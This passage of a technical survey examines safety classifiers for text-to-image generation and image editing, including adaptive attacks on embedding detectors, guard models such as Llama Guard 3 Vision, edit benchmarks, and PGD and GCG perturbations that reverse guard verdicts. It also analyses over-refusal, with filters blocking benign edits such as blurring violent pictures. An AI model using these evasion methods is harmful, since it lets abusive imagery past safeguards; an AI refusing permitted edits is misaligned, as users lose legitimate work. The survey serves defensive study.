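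With GuardT2I, raising α from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the share of prompts that passed the detector from 33% to 71%. Over the same range, the share of passing prompts that produced a sexual image fell from 36% to 13%. The overall success rate, which is the product of these two shares, peaked at 16%. When Yang and colleagues doubled the length of the search, to about half an hour per prompt, the highest success rate they saw was 24%.

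SafeGuider resisted the adaptive attack better. Before the attack, 0.46% of P4D's prompts both passed the detector and produced a harmful image, and the attack raised this to at most 1.84%. When the search was optimized only for evasion, 7.34% of prompts passed, but only 13.33% of those produced a harmful image.

The attack on HyPE reduced its recall from 99% to 35% at a middle setting, and to 12% when evasion had the most weight. Maljkovic and colleagues argue that prompts lose most of their harmful meaning by the time they evade the detector. Their example images support this, but recall does not measure how many of the missed prompts still produced a forbidden picture, so the result is not comparable with the other two.

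In both experiments that counted harmful images, prompts that were better at evading the detector were worse at producing such images, as one would expect with a shared encoder. The exact rates are less reliable. All three attacks build on MMA-Diffusion, so a different kind of search might succeed where these failed, and the rise from 16% to 24% suggests that more computing power alone would help the attacker. The developers also attacked their own defences, so they had little reason to keep strengthening the attacks.

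SafeGuider may have another weakness, because it reads only one of the 77 embeddings that steer Stable Diffusion. Its developers got a malicious prompt past the classifier by replacing that embedding, the marker's, with one from a harmless prompt and leaving the rest unchanged. They point out that an attacker cannot turn the resulting combination back into text, which protects a service that accepts only typed prompts. Still, the test confirms that the classifier's verdict may not match what the generator produces from the same embeddings.

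People who run an open model on their own computers can delete the detector, so these attacks matter mainly for online services built on public encoders. Such a service can keep its detector's weights secret. Latent Guard's trained layer has 1.3 million weights and took about 30 minutes to train on one graphics card, so an operator could also replace it often. But an attacker could train a substitute on the same encoder just as quickly and use it to develop attacks.

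No check of the prompt's embedding can reliably catch harmful content that the generator adds by itself, such as the nudity and injuries that Midjourney added to an image of a medical examination.

### Rewriting instead of refusing

A service that detects an unsafe prompt can also change it and generate a safe picture. Qi and colleagues argue that this is better for people who meant no harm but worded a request carelessly. SafeGuider's second step tries deleting tokens from a flagged prompt and ranks them by how much each deletion improves the safety score. It then searches for a combination of deletions that raises the score to 0.8 and keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original embedding. In their test, the complete system added about 12 seconds per prompt on average.

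Rewriting gave weaker protection than refusal. When SafeGuider refused flagged prompts, only 5.48% of I2P's sexual prompts produced a picture. When it rewrote them, every prompt produced a picture, and the nudity detector NudeNet found 83% less explicit content than without SafeGuider.

PromptSan, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, changes the embedding directly. A small classifier scores the text features from the generator's encoder. If the score is too high, the first version of PromptSan calculates which tokens contribute most to it and adjusts their embeddings in small steps to lower it. A white-box attacker performs the same kind of calculation, and both can produce an embedding that scores as safe but still leads the generator to draw something harmful, a risk that Xie and colleagues acknowledge.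 Their second version adds 20 artificial tokens, which they optimised beforehand with the help of an image classifier, to the end of a flagged prompt.

NudeNet, which counts feet and armpits among exposed body parts, found 659 such parts in the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from the I2P prompts. The first version of PromptSan reduced this to 43 and the second to 38. The prompts came from an existing collection, and nobody had optimised them to defeat PromptSan.

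HyPS, a companion to HyPE, edits the prompts that HyPE flags. It finds the words that contributed most to the classification and deletes them or replaces them with safer ones, for example "naked" with "clothed". After deletion, HyPE classified up to 85% of the flagged prompts as safe. Replacing the words with antonyms or a language model's suggestions preserved more of the meaning but worked for only about 65%.

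*DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, August 2026) needs no access to the generator's encoder. It starts only after an image classifier has judged a generated picture unsafe. A language model then proposes words to add to the prompt, and the generator makes a rough picture for each proposal. DiSCO favors proposals whose pictures resemble 25 safe images from the same generator more than 25 unsafe ones. At the default settings, it makes 180 rough pictures with 4 denoising steps each. The total of 720 steps is about what the generator would use for 14 normal pictures of 50 steps each.

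Across eight systems and four attacks, DiSCO reduced the average attack success rate from 32.9% to 18.8%. Much of this improvement may not depend on the search. In a separate test on 340 prompts that had all given unsafe pictures, 73.2% still did so after random words were added, compared with 63.1% after the full search. Zhang and colleagues also used NudeNet both to decide when DiSCO should start and to measure its success. A service that withheld every picture NudeNet flagged would have had an attack success rate of zero by this measure. DiSCO instead provides a replacement picture, which takes considerable computation.

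The case for rewriting is strongest when the detector has made a mistake. After a refusal, the user gets no picture but at least knows that something went wrong and can rephrase the request. A rewritten prompt produces a picture that may differ from what they asked for, perhaps without explanation. For instance, if HyPS changed "nude" to "clothed" in a request for bridesmaid dresses in nude tones, the result would make no sense.

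There is little evidence on how often rewriting spoils harmless requests. Qi and colleagues report that SafeGuider leaves the average match between picture and caption unchanged on 2,000 COCO captions. But its false positive rate was 0.15%, so it rewrote only about three of them, too few to noticeably affect the average even if all three pictures were wrong. Xie and colleagues show examples in which PromptSan's added tokens leave harmless pictures largely intact.

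DiSCO's test is more informative, because Zhang and colleagues applied it to each of 100 harmless captions. The score for how well the pictures matched the captions fell by an average of 4.7% for generators without other defences and 5.6% for those with them. Zhang and colleagues also note that the added words sometimes bring in things common in the training data, such as the cartoon Minions. A service could limit the damage by showing users the rewritten prompt and letting them accept or change it, but attackers would also learn which words to avoid.

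### Generators built into multimodal models

Detectors of this kind can work with encoders other than CLIP. Qi and colleagues tested SafeGuider on Flux, a newer image generator that uses both CLIP and a larger text encoder, T5. They reused their CLIP classifier and trained a new one for T5. The attack success rate fell from 64.55% to 6.44% on I2P's sexual prompts and from 96.43% to 0.41% on Ring-A-Bell's.

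Generators such as OpenAI's 4o image generation are a harder case, and none of the six methods above has results for one. In Stable Diffusion, the encoder finishes before the first denoising step, so a detector can examine a complete, fixed embedding. A multimodal model has no such clear boundary between processing the prompt and generating the image. Its activations change from layer to layer and with each new piece of text or image it produces. If it reasons about the request or rewrites it first, its activations at the end of the user's prompt may differ considerably from those at the start of image generation.

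A company could still train a classifier on those internal numbers, and might have to apply it at several points during generation. Outsiders could not do this for a closed model. They could run SafeGuider with a separate CLIP encoder, as its developers suggest, but they would lose the main argument for the method, which is that the detector and the generator share an encoder.

SafeGuider might also lose some of its robustness on a generator built into an autoregressive language model. In one adaptive test, Qi and colleagues added extra end-of-text markers to prompts, a trick that can weaken the safeguards of chatbots. It did not help against SafeGuider, which they attribute to differences between CLIP and autoregressive language models. If that explanation is right, the trick might work on a generator built into such a model.

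The four detectors also examine only text. When a user uploads a photograph and asks for a change, the output depends on the photograph's embedding as well as the prompt, so a classifier that examines only the text receives only part of the generator's input.

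## Classifiers that judge text and picture together

In image editing, a harmless instruction and a harmless picture can produce a harmful result. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) describes a Guardian test in which several chatbots removed religious head coverings from simulated portraits, although they refused some requests to remove dresses. Removing a scarf from someone dressed for skiing is an ordinary edit, and the portraits themselves were harmless. A check must therefore connect the instruction with what the picture shows, in this case that the scarf is a hijab.

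An edit can also make a harmful picture less harmful. A war photograph may break a service's rules on violence, but blurring the wounds makes it milder. If the service refuses this edit because the picture is violent, the user still has the more violent version.

### What separate checks cannot do

If a service classifies text and pictures separately and blocks a request when either is flagged, it cannot stop some harmful edits without also refusing harmless ones. Suppose someone wants to smear a neighbour by adding handcuffs to a photograph of them. If the text classifier flags the instruction, the service will also refuse an amateur actor who wants the same edit made to their own photograph. If the image classifier flags the neighbour's photograph, the service will refuse every edit of it, even a brighter background.

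Once the image classifier flags the war photograph, no instruction can change the verdict. Adding a joint classifier to the bundle does not help, because an extra test can only block more requests. The joint classifier has to replace the image classifier or be able to overrule it. The exception is pictures that a service should reject whatever the instruction, such as known images of child sexual abuse.

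A service could add up scores instead of combining verdicts, which is more flexible but still treats the text and the picture separately. Suppose a policy forbids pictures that mislead people about dangerous products, and users send two different instructions with photographs of two different bottles.

| | Apple juice | Drain cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| "Add a poison symbol" | Misleading | Harmless |
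| "Remove any poison symbol" | Harmless | Misleading |

Let a(t) be the score for the text and b(v) the score for the picture, and let the service block a request if a(t) + b(v) is at least θ. To block both misleading edits, it needs

a(add) + b(juice) ≥ θ and a(remove) + b(cleaner) ≥ θ

To allow both harmless edits, it needs

a(add) + b(cleaner) < θ and a(remove) + b(juice) < θ

The four scores must therefore add up to at least 2θ to block the misleading edits, but to less than 2θ to allow the harmless ones. No scores can meet both conditions, so a classifier can get all four requests right only if it computes something from the text and the picture together.

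A guard model that reads both text and picture can in principle detect harm that arises only from their combination, because one network processes both and each can affect how it interprets the other. In practice, models often miss this kind of harm. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) tested vision-language models on pictures and captions that were harmless separately but harmful together. The models reliably recognised the content of each but failed to infer the harm from the two together. Their verdicts also changed little when the researchers altered the details that determined the right answer.

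Training examples can target this weakness. The pipeline in *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) has a model write a question that looks ordinary alone but becomes harmful with a particular picture. Checks confirm that the text alone is harmless, the picture clearly shows the source of the risk, and answering would enable harm. Each picture that passes also gets a harmless question with a helpful answer, so that the trained model learns to refuse the combination rather than the picture. The examples are questions for a chatbot, but the same pairing would suit edit requests. A photograph of a neighbour could appear once with the handcuffs request and once with a request to brighten the background.

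### The design of Llama Guard 3 Vision

Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, describe a guard model for text and pictures that Meta released in November 2024. It has since been superseded, but its design is simple and well documented. Meta started from Llama 3.2 Vision, a general vision-language model with 11 billion weights, and trained it further to classify conversations. The model's input has four parts:

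- The policy is a numbered list of unsafe categories with a description of each. Meta used 13 categories, including violent crimes, privacy, hate and sexual content.
- The type of task tells the model whether to judge the user's message (prompt classification) or the chatbot's answer (response classification).
- The conversation contains the user's picture and all the messages so far.
- The output format tells the model to write "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the content is unsafe, to list the categories it violates on a new line.

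Meta used 22,500 pairs of prompts and pictures to train the model to classify prompts. To train it to classify responses, Meta used 40,034 examples that also included a response. People wrote the prompts, Meta's language models generated the responses, and either people or a large Llama model labelled the examples as safe or unsafe.

The team also varied the policy during training by removing a random selection of the categories that an example did not violate and shuffling the numbers of the rest. The model therefore had to read the list it was given rather than memorise that, say, category 10 was hate. This should also make it easier for an operator to leave out categories that do not matter to a particular service.

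In the privacy category, the model's verdict can depend on both the text and the picture. "Do you know the person in the image?" is harmless if the picture shows a cartoon character. But Meta trained the model to label an answer unsafe if it tries to identify a real person in the picture, even if it names the wrong person.

### Its results on unaltered inputs

Chi and colleagues compared the model with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model to which they gave the same policy.

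| Model | Task | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Prompt classification | 62.3% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o | Prompt classification | 84.3% | 48.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Response classification | 91.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | Response classification | 78.8% | 24.3% |

The comparison somewhat favours Meta's model, which was trained on Meta's own labels. The team also counted an example as "unsafe" whenever GPT-4o refused to classify it, which may have raised GPT-4o's false positive rate. The difference between the two tasks is more informative. Llama Guard 3 Vision missed almost two in five harmful prompts but fewer than one in ten harmful answers.

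Chi and colleagues attribute this gap to the ambiguity of prompts about pictures. Their example is the question "how do I buy this" with a picture of several objects. If the picture shows a gun and a lamp, whether the question is safe depends on which one the user means, and the guard model may be unable to determine that. The chatbot's answer usually makes it clear by discussing one or the other, so Chi and colleagues recommend response classification for such cases.

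On a service where 1 in 100 requests violates the policy, only about 11% of the prompt classifier's flags would be correct. These rates are all for inputs that nobody had altered to fool the model. It did much worse on pictures that the team altered to fool it.

Meta built Llama Guard 3 Vision for conversations in which a user asks about a picture and a chatbot answers in text, not for image generation. Several of the categories reflect this. Sexual content, for instance, means responses that contain erotica. The recall of 62.3% is therefore not an estimate of how many harmful edit requests the model would catch. However, the reason for the gap probably applies to image editing too. "Make this bigger" is as ambiguous as "how do I buy this", and the finished picture resolves the ambiguity as a chatbot's answer does, which gives an output check information that no input check can have.

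### Later guard models

Llama Guard 4, which followed in 2025, can process several pictures in one prompt. Meta trained it partly on its predecessor's data and added examples that mostly contained two to five pictures. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* reports a recall of 41% and a false positive rate of 9% for responses to prompts with one picture. With several pictures, recall was 61% and the false positive rate was the same.

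These numbers are far below the 91.6% of 2024, but they come from a different test, on which the older model, Llama Guard 3 Vision, had a recall of only about 31%. The new test gives every category equal weight, but this cannot explain the older model's drop, because its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was at least 69.8% in every category in 2024 and averaged about 30% on the new test. The new examples were probably much harder. The same model can evidently score very well or poorly depending on which examples its developer chooses, so an operator would have to test a guard model on requests from its own service.

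*GuardReasoner-Omni*, first published in February 2026, handles text, pictures, video and audio, and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained it on 181,000 examples, for which larger models had written sample reasoning. They then trained it further on examples where its verdicts were inconsistent, rewarding correct verdicts. To keep the reasoning short, they penalized length, but only when the model had judged both the prompt and the response correctly, so the penalty did not encourage shorter reasoning on examples it still got wrong.

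On five picture benchmarks, two of which pair pictures with text, the version with 7 billion weights averaged an F1 score of 92.4% for harmful prompts, compared with 38.8% for Llama Guard 4. Some of this lead is probably because the training examples came partly from the same collections as four of the five benchmarks. The lead was smaller for harmful responses, at 70.6% against 42.7%.

### Guard models that read a policy

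Other recent guard models judge a single picture under a policy that the operator writes. Google's ShieldGemma 2 is a vision-language model with 4 billion weights. Its input is a picture, a written rule and the question of whether the picture violates the rule. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) explains how it turns the answer into a score. If L_yes and L_no are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the words "Yes" and "No", the score is

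(exp(L_yes/T) + α) / (exp(L_yes/T) + exp(L_no/T) + 2α)

With T = 1 and α = 0, the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. A larger α moves every score towards 0.5. Because the output is a score rather than just "safe" or "unsafe", the operator can choose a threshold.

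ShieldGemma 2 did well on Google's own test, with F1 scores of 88.6% for sexual content, 93.7% for dangerous content and 85.0% for violence. But it does not take the user's instruction as input, so it could check an upload or a finished picture but not an edit request, which requires judging the picture and instruction together. Its developers also state that its scope excludes conversations that mix text and pictures, and harm that arises from a picture combined with text inside it.

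In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models follow the policy. They used an image editor to turn unsafe pictures into nearly identical safe ones, for instance by replacing a weapon with a camera. People labelled 62 such pairs under five policies. The most permissive policy allowed every picture, and the strictest prohibited even pictures of a couple embracing.

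Many guard models mostly applied the rules they had learned in training. When the team trained a model in the standard way on the most permissive policy, it called every picture safe and scored 0% under the other four. The best version of the team's guard model, trained with rewards for following the given policy, averaged 49.4% across the five policies. This was far better than the 32.8% of QwenGuard-7B, an earlier guard model, but only slightly better than the 48.7% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model. The test is small, but *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) used 2,000 examples and 28 policy variants and found the same brittleness in existing guard models.

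These results matter for editing, although neither team tested edit requests. Each service needs a policy on whether it may brighten a violent picture, and that policy will differ between a newspaper and an app for schoolchildren. Writing the policy achieves little if the guard model applies the rules from its training instead.

### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

Developers can use OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free online classifier. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced the current model, omni-moderation, which builds on GPT-4o and accepts both text and pictures. It returns an overall flag and, for each of 13 categories, a flag and a score between 0 and 1. It also reports whether each score applies to the text, the picture or both.

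Accepting a picture is not the same as checking it for everything. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), dated June 2026, lists seven of the 13 categories as text only:

- harassment
- threatening harassment
- hate
- threatening hate
- advice on illicit acts
- advice on illicit acts that involves violence or weapons
- sexual content involving minors

The other six apply to both text and pictures: sexual content, violence, graphic violence and three categories for self-harm. If a developer sends only a picture, the endpoint returns a score of 0 for each of the text-only categories. A developer could easily mistake this 0 for a sign that the picture is safe, when in fact the model did not check the picture for that category.

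For sexual images of children, OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected material to omni-moderation and offers approved organisations a separate classifier. The lack of image coverage for hate and harassment is more of a problem for image editing. Putting a banana in the hand of a Black footballer can be a racist insult, even though the original photograph and the instruction "add a banana" are each harmless. A hate category that covers only text can't detect the insult, because it depends on the picture.

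The June 2026 document gives accuracy figures only for text, from tests that OpenAI ran when it released the model in September 2024. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. Its own image products have more layers of checks, so we cannot infer from the endpoint's limits what ChatGPT would miss.

### Harm spread over several pictures

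Users can upload more than one picture, for example to put a person from one photograph into another. Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, tested classifiers on sets of pictures that are harmless on their own but harmful together. One set shows scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down, which together suggest a suicide by overdose. The test had 287 harmful sets and 287 harmless ones.

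| Model | Harmful sets caught | Harmless sets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 16.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 32.8% |
| MiShield | 92.0% | 9.8% |

The team trained its own model, MiShield, to name the important objects in each picture, explain how they are connected and then give a verdict. Before this training, the underlying model caught only 45% of the harmful sets. Even a fairly small model, with 8 billion weights, can therefore learn to combine evidence across pictures when trained on suitable examples.

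The comparison somewhat favors MiShield, because its training and test examples came from the same collection, while the other models were not trained on that collection. Lv and colleagues also joined the pictures into one composite for omni-moderation, which they treated as a service for single pictures. When they did the same for GPT-5.4, its recall fell from 75.6% to 58.5%, so the format may explain part of omni-moderation's poor result. The format cannot explain Llama Guard 4's poor result, because that model accepts several pictures and still missed nearly all the harmful sets.

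### EditSafetyBench

All the tests so far examine classifiers by themselves. EditSafetyBench, published in November 2026, tests complete editing services. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 660 pictures from an existing collection, with 30 safe and 30 unsafe in each of 11 categories. People made half of the pictures, and image generators made the rest.

The team combined every picture with the same nine instructions, which gave 5,940 requests. Three instructions were neutral: improve the quality, adjust the brightness, or crop the picture. Three reduced risk, for example by blurring sensitive details. The last three had an unsafe intent, such as adding unsafe elements. Because every picture got the same instructions, any difference in results between safe and unsafe pictures had to come from the pictures.

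Yang and colleagues sent all the requests to four systems: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini, Alibaba's online Qwen image editor, and a version of the Qwen editor that they ran locally. They counted a request as blocked if the system refused it or returned a persistent error. The local version of Qwen had no filter around it and blocked nothing. The other three systems blocked the following shares of the requests.

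| Picture | Instruction | Gemini | GPT | Qwen online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Safe | Risk-reducing | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| Safe | Unsafe intent | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe | Risk-reducing | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe intent | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% |

Gemini's and GPT's refusals depended mainly on the text. Across safe and unsafe pictures, Gemini refused 87.1% of edits with an unsafe intent and GPT refused 81.6%, and the picture's safety made almost no difference. They refused only 24.2% and 22.4% of neutral edits on unsafe pictures.

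Yang and colleagues also report that Gemini and GPT blocked 14.0% and 11.5% of benign edits. These averages include requests to make an unsafe picture milder, where the systems did worst. They blocked about one in five of these, nearly the rate for requests to brighten, sharpen or crop an unsafe picture. The results look like those of a picture check that takes little account of the instruction, whereas a joint judgement should separate the two kinds of request.

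False alarms were less common on everyday pictures. When the test was repeated with 200 ordinary photographs from another collection, Gemini blocked 3.6% of the benign edits and GPT 0.7%, compared with about 10.9% and 7.0% on EditSafetyBench's safe pictures. Many of the benchmark's safe pictures touch on a sensitive theme without breaking a rule, which seems to be enough to cause some refusals.

The systems were most sensitive to sexual pictures. Averaged over all nine instructions, GPT allowed 60.4% of edits of safe pictures in the sexual category but only 14.8% of edits of unsafe ones. For hate, it allowed slightly more edits of unsafe pictures (68.1%) than of safe ones (65.9%). Yang and colleagues point out that developers have worked on detecting nudity for more than a decade and that hate depends more on context. For unsafe political pictures, GPT allowed 70.4% of edits and Gemini 34.8%,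 although OpenAI's policy explicitly covers political content and Google's does not.

The way the team chose its pictures may have affected these differences. To get clear cases, they scored the whole collection with omni-moderation and took the unsafe pictures with the highest scores. But omni-moderation does not score pictures for hate or harassment, so in those categories it must have ranked them by signs of violence, sex or self-harm, and the pictures the team took may not have been the most hateful.

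The team also suspects that GPT reacts to keywords, because it refused every request with one unsafe instruction but allowed 33% of requests with another, even though omni-moderation gave the two texts the same score. That is possible, but the instructions also differ in meaning. The one GPT always refused was to add unsafe elements, and the other was to make existing content prominent, which is less plainly harmful.

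### Whether to refuse a neutral edit

EditSafetyBench counts refusing a neutral edit of an unsafe picture as a success, though Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this is debatable. They argue that making a sexual or hateful picture look better helps it spread. The argument against refusal is that the instruction is innocent, the picture already exists and the edit may add no harm. Any basic photo app can adjust brightness, so refusing such an edit often prevents very little.

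The answer should depend on what is wrong with the picture. If it is an intimate photograph shared without consent, sharpening it makes the abuse worse, and a service has good reason to refuse every edit except perhaps one that hides the person. If it shows police beating a demonstrator, a refusal mostly hinders journalists and witnesses. The benchmark treats both kinds of picture alike. Its category definitions come from a 2022 OpenAI content policy and include protests, ballot boxes and people with health problems. To get a perfect score, a system would have to refuse to brighten some pictures that most people would consider acceptable.

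For this reason, the refusal rates of 24.2% and 22.4% do not show that Gemini and GPT failed on the other three quarters of these requests. The blocked risk-reducing edits are clearer mistakes, because refusing to blur a violent picture protects hardly anyone. Yang and colleagues suggest combining an image guard model that can follow different policies, such as Piao and colleagues' model, with a rule that considers the purpose of the edit. Such a system could allow edits that reduce harm, block those that amplify it, and follow the operator's policy on neutral ones.

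The benchmark measured whether the models allowed each edit, not what the resulting pictures showed, so some of the allowed edits with an unsafe intent may have been harmless. The tested models were also not the newest when the results appeared. OpenAI had already added combined analysis of input images and prompts with Images 2.5, so the percentages may not apply to its current service.

EditSafetyBench also leaves out edits like the handcuffs and the banana, in which both parts are harmless. The text of its unsafe instructions makes their purpose clear, so a text classifier could catch them without the picture. In *When the Editing Intent Is Split* (October 2026), Ye, Fan and colleagues reported that 68.28% of harmful requests got past refusal on the newer GPT Image 2 when the text and the pictures each carried only part of the intent. They also found that checks that first reconstructed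 the complete edit rejected substantially more of these requests.

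## How small changes to an input reverse a classifier's verdict

A classifier that judges text and picture together can still misjudge a picture altered to fool it. Attackers have good reason to alter pixels rather than words, because rewording a prompt often spoils the picture they want. A photograph with slightly different pixel values still shows the same person, and the instruction is unchanged, so the generator will probably return the edit the attacker wanted.

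### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest image classifier multiplies every colour value in the picture by a weight and adds up the results:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the colour values, rescaled from 0 to 1, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a constant. The classifier turns the score z into a probability that the picture is unsafe, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and higher scores give higher probabilities.

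Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε. Moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign (up if the weight is positive, down if it is negative) raises the score by

ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average absolute weight. Moving every value the opposite way lowers the score by the same amount. The shift grows with n, the number of values, even though ε stays the same.

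Llama Guard 3 Vision processes pictures in pieces of 560 by 560 pixels. With three colours per pixel, one piece has 940,800 values. Suppose a linear classifier for such a piece has an average absolute weight of 0.0001, and ε is 8/255. Changing one value shifts the score by only about 0.000003, but changing all of them shifts it by

940,800 × 0.0001 × 8/255 ≈ 2.95

A picture to which this classifier assigns a 90% probability of being unsafe has a score of about 2.20. The attacker can lower the score to about −0.75, a probability of 32%, and so reverse the verdict without changing any value in the picture by more than about 3% of its range.

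Random changes of the same size barely affect the score, because about half of them raise it and the rest lower it. If all the weights in the example had the same size, random changes would typically shift the score by ε × 0.0001 × √940,800, or about 0.003. The attacker's changes have nearly 1,000 times the effect because they all move the score in the same direction.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and tested it on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original digits and 99% after they changed each pixel by 0.25 in the most damaging direction. That change is much larger than 8/255, but people could still read the digits, and each picture had only 784 values.

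### Finding the changes in a deep network

Guard models are deep networks, in which a pixel has no fixed weight because its effect depends on the other pixels. An attacker who has the model can instead calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each colour value rises. For very small changes, the gradient works like the weights of a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which calculates the gradient once and moves every colour value by ε, up or down depending on the sign of its entry in the gradient.

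A single step is the best possible attack only if the network behaves linearly over the whole distance. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are nearly linear because designers make them that way to ease training. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements that contradict this. The networks were considerably less linear in the direction of the gradient-sign change than in random directions. The linear example therefore explains how tiny changes can add up, but it is not an accurate model of a deep network.

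Projected gradient descent, or PGD, copes with this by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the rule essentially as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, and L is the loss, which for an unsafe picture rises as the classifier's probability of "unsafe" falls. ∇L(xₜ) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values, and α is the step size. If a colour value has moved more than ε from the original, the projection Π resets it to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a colour value of 120 might go to 122, 124 and back to 122 as the gradient changes, but it cannot go above 128 or below 112.

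Such a search could get stuck at a poor result. To test for this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures. For each picture, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other attacks based only on gradients would not do much better.

Results on image safety classifiers support the use of repeated steps but lend less support to this conjecture. *UnsafeBench* (2024) tested specialised classifiers and general vision-language models prompted to judge pictures. The perturbation budget was 0.01, or about 2.6/255. The table gives the share of real-world pictures that each classifier still judged correctly after perturbation, counting only those it had judged correctly before.

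| Classifier | Random noise | One gradient step | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 100% | 49.7% | 0.2% | 17.0% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | 100% | 60.3% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| NudeNet | 100% | 10.5% | 0.0% | 9.2% |
| LLaVA (vision-language) | 94.5% | 78.4% | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| InstructBLIP (vision-language) | 99.5% | 62.1% | 47.2% | 16.3% |

Random noise barely affected the specialised classifiers, but PGD, a gradient-based attack, fooled them almost every time. The two vision-language models resisted PGD better but did much worse against DeepFool, another gradient-based attack, so testing them with PGD alone would have overstated their robustness.

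Most of the classifiers were also easier to fool with AI-generated pictures than with real-world ones. They tended to be less confident about the AI-generated pictures, so a smaller shift could reverse the verdict. This matters for output checks because they classify only AI-generated pictures.

### Why text is harder to search

An attacker can make a pixel 3% brighter but can't change a word by a similarly small amount, because text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and each token has to be replaced whole. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, which is too many to try. The gradient is only a rough guide to which replacement will help, because it describes the effect of very small changes and every replacement is a large one.

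Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a common white-box method for text, uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, runs the classifier on some of them, and keeps the best. Each step needs many runs of the classifier, whereas a PGD step needs only one gradient calculation. GCG often produces a string of gibberish at the end of the prompt, which a person would notice at once.

An attacker who can change a prompt's embedding directly can search for adversarial changes as easily as in an image. *PromptSafe* (2025) describes a defence for Stable Diffusion in which a small classifier scores the prompt's embedding and determines how strongly to steer the generator away from unsafe content. Projected gradient descent on the embedding reduced this classifier's accuracy from 99.13% to 69.63% on malicious prompts and from 93.00% to 81.50% on harmless ones. The share of unsafe images changed less,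 rising from 6.25% to 11.00%. This attack does not work on a service that accepts only typed prompts.

### Llama Guard 3 Vision under attack

Chi and colleagues at Meta tested Llama Guard 3 Vision with PGD on 100 harmful conversations that included a picture, and with GCG on another 100 that contained only text. The attacks were white-box, which is realistic for this model because anyone can download its weights. The table shows the share of harmful prompts or responses that the model classified as safe.

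| What the model judged | What the attack changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a picture | The picture, by up to 8/255 | 21% | 70% |
| Response in a conversation with a picture | The picture, by up to 8/255 | 6% | 22% |
| Text prompt | The prompt, by adding a suffix | 4% | 72% |
| Response in a text conversation | The prompt, by adding a suffix | 16% | 30% |
| Response in a text conversation | The response, by adding a suffix | 16% | 75% |

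With only 100 conversations per attack, a figure such as 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The prompts with pictures also seem to have been easier than average, since the model missed 21% of them before the attack, compared with almost 40% in Meta's larger test.

The model's detection rates differed before the attacks, so this comparison uses the share of correct verdicts that each attack reversed. The model caught 79 of the 100 harmful prompts with pictures before the attack and 30 afterwards, so PGD reversed 49 of 79 correct verdicts, or 62%. The suffix reversed 71% of correct verdicts on text prompts. For responses, the attacks reversed 17%, both when they changed the picture and when they added a suffix to the prompt.

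Responses are inherently about as easy to disguise as prompts. When Chi and colleagues put the suffix in the response itself, they reversed 70% of the correct verdicts, almost the same share as for prompts. The model judges a response mainly by its text, so changes to the prompt have little effect on the verdict. To exploit this weakness in practice, an attacker would have to make the chatbot write the suffix as part of its answer, which is much harder than typing it into a prompt.

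Chi and colleagues also gave their attacks an unrealistic advantage by optimising them with knowledge of the harmful response, which a real attacker would usually not see because the service would have blocked it. They consider the results a reasonable upper bound on the model's vulnerability in practice. That is fair with respect to the attacker's knowledge, but a more thorough search might still do better. They used a step size of 0.1 for PGD. If this is on the same scale as the budget, each step is more than three times the 8/255 limit, and smaller steps might find changes that these missed.

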